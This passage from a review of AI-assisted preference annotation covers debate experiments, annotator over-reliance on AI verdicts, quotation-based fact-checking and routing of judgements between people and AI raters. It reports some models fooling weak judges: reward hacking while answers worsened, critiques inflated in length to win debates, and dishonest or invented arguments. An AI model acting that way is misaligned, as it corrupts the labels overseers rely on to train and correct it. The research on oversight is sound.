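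The experiment was small, with 100 questions and four participants. The researchers left out a fifth, who got 89% right without help, because they wanted to study people who needed it. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which real annotators seldom do. They also sometimes accepted confident falsehoods. The combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence of 99% on 89 questions, but was right on only 88% of them.

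### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could judges open the story? | Rounds of argument | Comparison | Accuracy without and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Yes, for 90 seconds | 1 | Story and extracts | No clear change |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, for up to 5 minutes | 2 | Story and extracts | 74.8%, 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | 2.7 on average | One adviser | 74%, 84% |
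| Khan and colleagues | No | 3 | One adviser | 78%, 88% |

Michael and colleagues suggest that their open-ended format helped, because a debater who might face another round has more reason to avoid false claims. The number of rounds alone is a less convincing explanation. Two rounds did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, yet the successful human debates averaged fewer than three rounds. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after only one or two.

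Access to the text probably matters more. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and a good selection of extracts, so the arguments could add little. When the story was hidden, every useful fact had to come from the debaters or the adviser. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. About four in five of the human judges they surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations. Bowman and colleagues' participants could open the story and still gained a lot, but they started without any extracts and used the chatbot to find them. Much of the benefit in all these experiments may therefore come from finding the right passage.

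Hiding the text from the judge was originally a substitute for using AI that reasons better than the judge. Irving and colleagues wanted to study such AI, but it did not exist for most tasks, so they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Hiding the text also resembles limited time in one respect, since an annotator with five minutes can read only about a quarter of a 5,000-word story.

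Unlike a judge who cannot see the source, an annotator who has it can look up a claim they doubt, which makes lying riskier. The judge depends entirely on the verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues note that without them a dishonest debater could make up a different story. In preference feedback on code, running a test could serve the same purpose as a quotation.

Reading a debate also takes attention. Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read, far less than the 21 minutes for the story. But if the judge were comparing two 300-word replies, a debate of that length would more than double the reading.

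### Trials without a hidden text

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead of fiction, but judges still could not see the scientific articles the debaters cited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave the debaters no private text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known questions about science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words per side. The researchers recruited 507 people across all experiments and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

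Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debates may not have caused the whole rise, because the debate group started lower and people who guessed both times would also tend to move from 41% towards 50%. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. They also lacked expertise in the subject, so the results are less informative about annotators who know enough but lack time.

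Combining independent judgements helped more than discussion did. When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, groups who read the debate and then discussed the question were no more accurate after the discussion (62.2%) than before it (63.0%).

Evidence is mixed on whether honesty has an advantage. Khan and colleagues found that it does with verified quotations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their initial answer, models arguing for false claims in conversation were as persuasive as models arguing for true ones. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. These results apply more directly to consultancy than to debate, where an opponent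 could have challenged the false claims.

An opponent may not always be able to find the mistake in an argument. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics problems in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. This was not a significant problem in Michael and colleagues' own debates about stories, where a single quotation could often settle a point.

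### Using debate to produce training labels

To train a model with debate, developers would use the judge's verdicts as the reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for this training to make a model safe. One requirement is that doing well in debates implies being mostly honest, which is a version of Irving and colleagues' claim.

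Recent tests of debate as a source of training labels use AI judges, since training needs far more verdicts than people can give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave the judge the whole problem and proposed solution, as an annotator would normally have. On programming and logic problems, a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, and cut false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Removing the later rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

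*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and the model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%.

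The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain a complicated error. Debates before human judges might need a similar limit, because length can sway people strongly.

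## Showing evidence, and the danger of deferring to the assistant

Much of the benefit in the debate experiments seems to have come from finding the right passage. An assistant can do that without arguing for an answer or giving a verdict. Leaving out the verdict can make a large difference, because annotators often accept a verdict even when it is wrong.

### Why annotators defer

Over-reliance means following an assistant's wrong advice where the annotator alone would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure the two separately, by observing how people respond to good advice and to bad advice. Researchers also need to compare these responses with unaided work. If people get 50% of items wrong after bad advice, but would have got 40% of the same items wrong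 without it, the advice accounts for only 10 percentage points of the error rate.

Deferring to the assistant can be a sensible use of time. Suppose checking its verdict takes two minutes and catches half of its errors. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the annotator finds one error for every ten checks, or 20 minutes of work. If it is right 98% of the time, finding one error takes 100 checks, or more than three hours. An annotator paid per item earns nothing extra for that work.

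*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this cost-benefit account with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because checking an explanation was much less work than solving a harder maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money. Many explanations don't save this much effort. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a question about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

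An annotation task can also make agreeing easier than disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The interface presented the figures as extracted by AI, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to click. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). A developer who asks annotators to justify disagreeing with an AI rater, but not agreeing with it, creates a similar incentive.

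In the same experiment, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. But deference probably had little to do with some of the accepted errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

Suggestions can influence annotators without saving them time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Labels suggested by a language model did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and shifted their choices strongly towards the model's. The task was subjective, so these changes were not necessarily errors. But the model's measured performance was significantly higher when the researchers tested it against the assisted labels. Developers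 who use assisted annotators to produce reference labels could therefore overestimate the assistant's performance.

### GopherCite's quotations

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues made an early attempt to give annotators evidence they could check quickly. They trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to answer a question and support the answer with a quotation from a web page. Software restricted the quotation to the source's exact words.

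Annotators saw two answers to the same question, each with its quotation. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 of these pairs. Like the annotators, it received the quotations but not the full pages.

Menick and colleagues argue that a short quotation takes less effort to check than a link to a whole page. Annotators judged the best model's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation.

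A genuine quotation can still support a false answer. The page may be wrong or describe a fictional world, and the model may choose a misleading extract from a reliable source. GopherCite was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers. Annotators who see only the evidence the answering model selected can't tell what it left out, much like a judge with a single adviser. A separate assistant that looks for evidence on both sides could reduce this problem.

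### An assistant for checking facts

Jain and colleagues built an assistant of this kind at Google DeepMind and tested it on the Gemini sentences that their unaided annotators had checked for accuracy, 1,918 in all. The reference labels came from the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. For each sentence, the assistant did the following:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
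2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It copied out the most relevant quotations word for word.
4. It explained what the quotations implied about each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. If 20 out of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, the score was 61%.

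The assistant was right 87.7% of the time when used as an AI rater, compared with 75.1% for individual annotators working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided annotators was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

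The improvement was small partly because the 280 sentences made up only 15% of the total. Even perfect human judgements on them would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than the people were. They gave nine groups different kinds of help and a tenth group no help, with about 72 people in each group. The table gives the accuracy of individual annotators for five of the ten groups.

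| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

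The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. The researchers report only that accuracy there was significantly lower than without help.

Selected quotations were the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences. They raised it when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

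The assistant's reasoning and verdicts gave annotators a larger boost when it was right, but most of this gain disappeared when it was wrong. This happened even though annotators had the same quotations in front of them and had read warnings that the assistant could be mistaken. Showing evidence therefore isn't enough to prevent over-reliance if a verdict appears beside it. People still over-relied on the assistant when a confidence score was added.

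The debate format avoided over-reliance but did not help people even when the assistant was right. It showed them about twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, so many may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained their model to argue both sides, so we can infer little from the result about better debates.

Whether to show a verdict depends on how often the assistant is right. Based on the figures in the table, and assuming that people responded in the same way, verdicts would produce more accurate judgements than quotations alone if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, annotators would be right about 82% of the time with verdicts and 78% with only quotations. But the developer would then get more accurate judgements by using the assistant's verdicts directly. Hiding the verdict makes most sense on items where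 human judgement can still improve accuracy.

All nine kinds of help made people slower. Showing search results alone slowed them most, possibly because there was more to read.

Paying for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance in another test, where annotators earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right. When the assistant was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate than unaided annotators. Beck and colleagues also found no clear benefit from a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants. These results seem to conflict with the maze experiments, where higher pay did reduce over-reliance. One possible reason is that anyone can check a route through a maze with enough effort, but extra effort may not settle a difficult factual claim. Annotators may also have thought they were unlikely to earn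 the bonuses.

### Explanations compared with retrieved passages

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, using facts from Wikipedia. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had based on the same passages. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

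| Help shown | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | Not given |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took less than half the time. A developer who looked only at these averages would choose explanations and miss that people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said they had found the wrong explanation convincing or knew too little about the topic to question it.

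Showing people the passages along with the explanation took them as long as reading the passages alone and did not reliably improve their accuracy. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. Each group had just 16 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but they fit Jain and colleagues' finding that people over-rely on a verdict even when the evidence is next to it.

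Showing people ChatGPT's explanations for and against a claim also reduced over-reliance, but people became less accurate when its ordinary explanation would have been right. They often chose the side that sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the wrong one. In one case, the explanation against a claim correctly ranked a baseball manager fifth, but the explanation for it ranked the manager third.

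Explanations save time that could be used to collect more labels, but extra labels do not remove errors that annotators share. If five annotators read the same wrong explanation and each has a 35% chance of judging the claim correctly, their majority verdict is right only 24% of the time. If they read passages instead and each has a 54% chance, the majority is right 57% of the time.

### What changes with practice

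Jain and colleagues got their best result by showing people search results and quotations, then taking a majority vote. They collected about six judgements per sentence from 264 people. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 84.5%. Combining these majority verdicts with the AI rater's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

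However, the 89.3% is based on judgements from the first round of the experiment, while the 91.3% comes from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before. So some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A further round tested people from the same pool with and without help. By then, unaided annotators were right 82.7% of the time across all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, a gain slightly larger than the six points that quotations had added for less practised annotators.

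Quotations no longer made a significant difference. When the AI rater handled the other sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% with majority votes from unaided people and 90.5% when people saw quotations. The unaided votes therefore produced half of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though each sentence had fewer judgements than before. Showing people everything the assistant produced, including its verdicts and confidence score, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

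Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unaided accuracy to annotators' experience with this task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks. The annotators who kept returning may also have been better at the work from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. Either way, help that benefits newcomers may be useless or harmful to the experienced annotators who produce much professional preference data. A developer would need to retest an assistant as its annotators improve and whenever the assistant changes.

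### Deciding before seeing advice

Developers who want to show annotators a verdict can ask them to make their own judgement first. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step designed to make people think before they accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The paper found no significant difference between the three designs and mainly reports their combined results.

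When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. The forcing designs reduced this to 48%, and the share of people who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. That was still well below the 49% who found it without any AI. Across all the meals, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with immediate advice.

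Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca's comment that participants disliked these designs. Annotators cannot easily skip a step their employer requires, but those paid per item have a reason to rush it. The benefit of forcing designs was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so it may depend on whom a developer recruits.

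Deciding before seeing the advice also means that the advice saves little of the time it otherwise might. An annotator who needs seven minutes to compare two long answers still has to spend them, then read the advice and perhaps reconsider. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure this extra time. They suggest using forcing designs only on the small share of items where these designs are likely to improve the decision.

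On items with a reference label, the initial choice lets the developer measure over-reliance directly, by counting how often advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. It also preserves an independent human judgement in case the assistant later proves unreliable.

### From single sentences to preference comparisons

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare these designs in preference annotation. Jain and colleagues' experiment is the closest substitute, but it covers one task, one assistant and crowd annotators. The Gemini replies date from late 2023 and early 2024, and replies from current models probably contain fewer obvious errors. Each sentence in the experiment also had a right answer that someone could look up, whereas a preference comparison may depend on how clear or useful each response is.

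Comparisons also contain far more to check. In the experiments on different kinds of help, people checked about 14 sentences an hour, so checking two answers of 15 sentences each would take about two hours. A developer would therefore have to select a few sentences for checking. If the assistant selects them, annotators can over-rely on it in a less visible way, by assuming that every sentence it did not select is correct.

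The amount of evidence could also mislead annotators. Voters on Search Arena favoured answers with citations even when the citations were irrelevant, so annotators might prefer whichever answer has more quotations beside it. Showing evidence both for and against each answer, with a similar amount beside each, might reduce this effect.

The full checking procedure in Skywork-Reward-V2 gave annotators both evidence and AI opinions, so we cannot tell which of them improved the reward model. A cleaner experiment could use pairs of programs in which only one passes a set of tests. One group of annotators could see the output of selected test runs, a second could also see an AI rater's verdict, and a third could see the verdict only after making a choice. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for the pairs the AI rater gets right and the pairs it gets wrong, because an average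 over both can hide over-reliance, as it did for ChatGPT's explanations.

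## Choosing which judgements to give to people

Helping annotators with every item takes time, and the help can lead them to repeat an assistant's mistakes. A developer can instead use routing, in which AI raters judge most items and people judge only those where a human judgement is likely to improve the result. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy considerably in recent experiments, but the methods tested so far captured little of that gain.

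### Replacing annotators altogether

Developers have used AI raters in place of some annotators since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. People wrote a list of principles, and a model chose which of two replies followed them better. Anthropic used these choices to train its model to be harmless, but still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness. Training on AI raters' judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In 2023, Google researchers used it to train a model to write summaries, and found that people liked them about as much as summaries from a model trained with RLHF.

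AI raters can follow the same instructions as people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers gave AI raters the human annotators' guidelines, without the sentences about using chatbots, and added up to eight labelled example pairs. People can then focus on producing a small set of carefully checked examples, which the AI raters use to judge many more comparisons.

Some tasks don't need a human judge. Software can run tests on a program or compare a mathematical answer with a known one, and a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid. Reinforcement learning can use the result directly as the reward. These checks aren't affected by fatigue or a preference for longer answers, but they cover only what someone has specified. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues found, a program can pass a few simple tests and still be wrong. A valid proof may also prove something slightly different from what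 the user meant.

The leading laboratories still use people in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs that the company gives to workers on data platforms, and says that later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to changes in how it grades outputs during reinforcement learning. None of these statements gives the share of judgements that people make.

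Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for whether an AI rater can replace human annotators on a particular task. The developer collects labels from at least three people on 50 to 100 items, then checks whether the AI rater matches the group as well as an individual annotator does, allowing for its lower cost. At least one of the six models they tried passed on nine of ten datasets.

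If most annotators miss the same flaw, an AI rater can pass the test by missing it too, and one that catches it may fail. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the AI rater with a single expert, which avoids this problem if the expert notices the flaw.

### Whether people are still needed

AI raters are often more accurate than the people they would replace. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of a varied set of questions correctly, while majority votes of three people were right on 49.9%. Part of this gap arose because some questions required specialist knowledge and the participants were not experts.

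A less accurate judge can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested this with two AI raters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and committees of three people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, while people's errors and a model's had a correlation of 0.41. If the right answer were always picked when either source had it, accuracy would be 74.9% with the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% with people and one model. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

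This is good evidence that people add information, but it covers only one pair of models. A different pair might make less similar errors, and a second AI rater costs far less than three people.

Another argument is that people should decide which values a model learns. They can do some of this by writing principles, as in Constitutional AI, without comparing outputs. But principles leave many cases open, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* argues that AI cannot reliably work out what people want in unfamiliar situations. This is a better reason to ask people about new or contested cases than to have them label thousands of routine ones, where they may skim two replies and pick the longer one without considering the values involved.

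People can also check the AI raters. An AI rater may have the same blind spots as the model it judges, and training can teach that model to exploit them. In the debate experiments, for example, a model's scores from an AI judge kept rising while its answers got worse. A developer who has replaced every human annotator could easily miss this. Checking for it requires far fewer human judgements than labelling the whole dataset, but the people checking must be able to recognise the errors.

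### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues measure how much routing could help with two quantities. Opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the AI rater gets wrong. Risk is the share that the AI rater gets right and people get wrong. Then:

accuracy with perfect routing = AI rater's accuracy + opportunity

gain over the better source = the smaller of opportunity and risk

The second line holds because people's accuracy equals the AI rater's accuracy plus the opportunity minus the risk. Perfect routing beats the AI rater by the opportunity when the AI rater is more accurate, and beats people by the risk when people are more accurate.

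With Sonnet as the AI rater, Shi and colleagues' 3,957 items, some of them preference comparisons, divide as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so perfect routing would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Routing can't help with the other 22%, because neither had the right answer. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7% of items, but the two often failed on the same items.

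Asking people about more items does not necessarily raise accuracy. When only one source was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time (15.5% of all items, against 12.7% for people). Suppose a router starts with Sonnet's answers and switches to people's on half of the items that only people got right, but also on a quarter of those that only Sonnet got right. Accuracy rises by 0.5 × 12.7 − 0.25 × 15.5 = 2.5 points. If it switches on half of each, accuracy falls by 1.4 points.

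People's advantage over Sonnet depended on the task. In a test about household robots, people were better at recognising unsafe tasks but more likely to refuse safe ones. They refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people accepted one that Sonnet refused.

In the preference comparisons, Shi and colleagues used the original user's choice as the reference label. When human annotators and Sonnet disagreed about two nearly identical replies, the annotators matched the user's choice 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. When they disagreed about replies that differed more, Sonnet matched it 75 times and the annotators 28 times. The annotators did not see the earlier conversation, which may have affected their choices.

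Routing probably helps less with ordinary preference data. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because routing can improve little when one source is nearly always right.

### What the tested routers achieved

Shi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing between human and AI answers based on confidence. The first used whichever answer had the higher confidence score. The second used the human answer when the AI rater's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both scores to predict how likely each source was to be right. Only the threshold rule can save annotators' time, because the other two can't be applied until people have answered.

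The researchers tested these rules on 260 combinations of datasets, AI raters, confidence measures and kinds of help for annotators. They picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which should have inflated the routers' accuracy. It still averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

The results look slightly better when all the test items are pooled. The best rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0%, about one point more than Sonnet alone, while perfect routing would have reached 79.1%. Pooling can change the result because the better source varies between datasets, so beating the better source on each dataset is harder than beating Sonnet overall.

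Some routers gave people almost no items to judge. When Gemini was the AI rater, the rule that used both confidence scores always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 items where people could have corrected Gemini's judgement. The threshold rule chose Gemini on 98% of items.

Shi and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. Its instructions described the strengths of each, based on the results of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On average, this method did not do significantly better than using only people or only the AI.

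The router's decisions were also unstable. Its choice between people and AI changed on 20 of 54 logic puzzles when the researchers added worked examples to the instructions. For the same puzzle, its output justified choosing people by the need for careful step-by-step work, and choosing AI by the need for formal reasoning. Both reasons are plausible, which suggests that general rules about what people do well are too vague for routing single items.

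### Why confidence scores miss the AI's errors

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Routing also requires the score to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. In Shi and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among the people on a committee.

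Improving an AI rater's calibration may not help find its errors. Suppose the rater judges 60% of a set of transcripts correctly but reports 95% confidence in every answer. Lowering every score to 60% calibrates the scores, but they are still identical, so no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence when it judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. None had an AUROC much above 0.50 on these tasks, though the best reached 0.81 on a broader set of questions. The strengths of people and the AI also seemed to differ most in detecting deception. People were better at noticing social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

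Asking an AI rater the same question several times does not always reveal an error either. Shi and colleagues sampled five answers per item from each AI rater and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right. The router settled ties in confidence in favour of the AI rater, so it used Sonnet's answer even when all three people agreed on the correct one.

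Low confidence can also mark items that are hard for everyone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini got 37.7% of the questions where it was least confident right, but unaided individuals got only 28.4% of them right. Using one person's answer to each of these questions instead of the model's would therefore have lowered accuracy. A router needs to predict where people will do better than the AI, and the AI's confidence is only a rough guide to that.

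Over the whole test, the best routing scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. That is about four extra correct answers out of 952, and a study of this size would detect a real gain that small only about one time in 20. Perfect routing would have added 8.9 points, for a score of about 78%. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the gain from routing was larger, at 1.6 points.

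### How assistance can shrink the opportunity

If people see an AI's suggestions before they answer, their errors may become more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. One showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other was subtask delegation, in which Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

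| Help shown | AI rater | People's accuracy, all items | People's accuracy, AI rater wrong | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 72% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Subtask delegation | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 71% |

The last column for the two kinds of help can be calculated from the other figures. With candidate answers, for example, the opportunity is 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1%, down from 12.7%. Overall accuracy was higher with subtask delegation, but a router had less to gain. A developer who planned to use only people's answers might therefore prefer subtask delegation, while one who planned to combine them with Gemini's would have reason to avoid it.

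People mostly reviewed the assistants' answers instead of adding their own. On one set of cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the person had nothing left to answer. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, people seldom chose the right one. On the preference comparisons, they chose it in 16% of the cases where they picked a listed candidate, even though they could not see which one Sonnet favoured.

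In one comparison, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The film had apparently come up earlier in the conversation, which the annotators could not see. Both assistants treated the film question as a mistake, and all six annotators they helped chose the other reply. The three unaided annotators chose the reply with the film question, as the original user had.

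These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the drop. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The assistants also worked without web search, while the AI raters could search on two of the factual datasets. On one of these, people who saw candidate answers were 26.3 points less accurate than unaided people, and poor suggestions probably explain part of that. Each kind of help used a different model, so the figures can't show which design is better.

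*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a similar pattern with two candidate answers on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. People became 17.4 points more accurate where the AI was right, but only 5.3 points more accurate where it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

The same study tried subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, asked people about the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and combined all the answers. On web-search questions, accuracy rose from 45% for unaided people to 55%, while the AI alone got 30%. On reading questions, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but GPT-5-mini also scored 62.5% alone and asked people about only 0.5% of the parts. The search result is therefore a better example of people and AI complementing each other, although it covers only 20 questions.

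When the task was detecting deception, unaided majority votes judged 9 of 17 transcripts correctly, while subtask delegation got all 17 wrong. The model split up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Guessing yes or no would normally get about half right, so the final answers probably didn't address the question at all. Shi and colleagues later had the model explain how each subtask related to the overall question.

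### Routing preference comparisons

In preference feedback, the purpose of routing is to train a better model with fewer human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the comparisons that an AI rater has probably got wrong and send those to people. The method works in rounds:

1. An AI rater labels every pair of answers.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then uses it to score the same pairs.
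3. Where the reward model strongly agrees with a label, the developer keeps it. Where it strongly disagrees, the developer reverses the label.
4. People label a batch of the remaining pairs, starting with those where the reward model disagrees most.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, counting each human label several times, and returns to the third step.

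The reward model can find some of the AI rater's mistakes because it learns the main patterns in the labels. If the AI rater usually prefers accurate summaries but mistakenly picks an inaccurate one, that label conflicts with the pattern, and the reward model gives the chosen summary a low score.

Xu and colleagues tested this by having people label 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of a dataset of Reddit post summaries. At 419 seconds per comparison of two long answers, labelling 6% of 100,000 pairs would take about 700 hours, compared with 11,600 for all of them.

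The researchers then trained language models on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's outputs with those of the starting model. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
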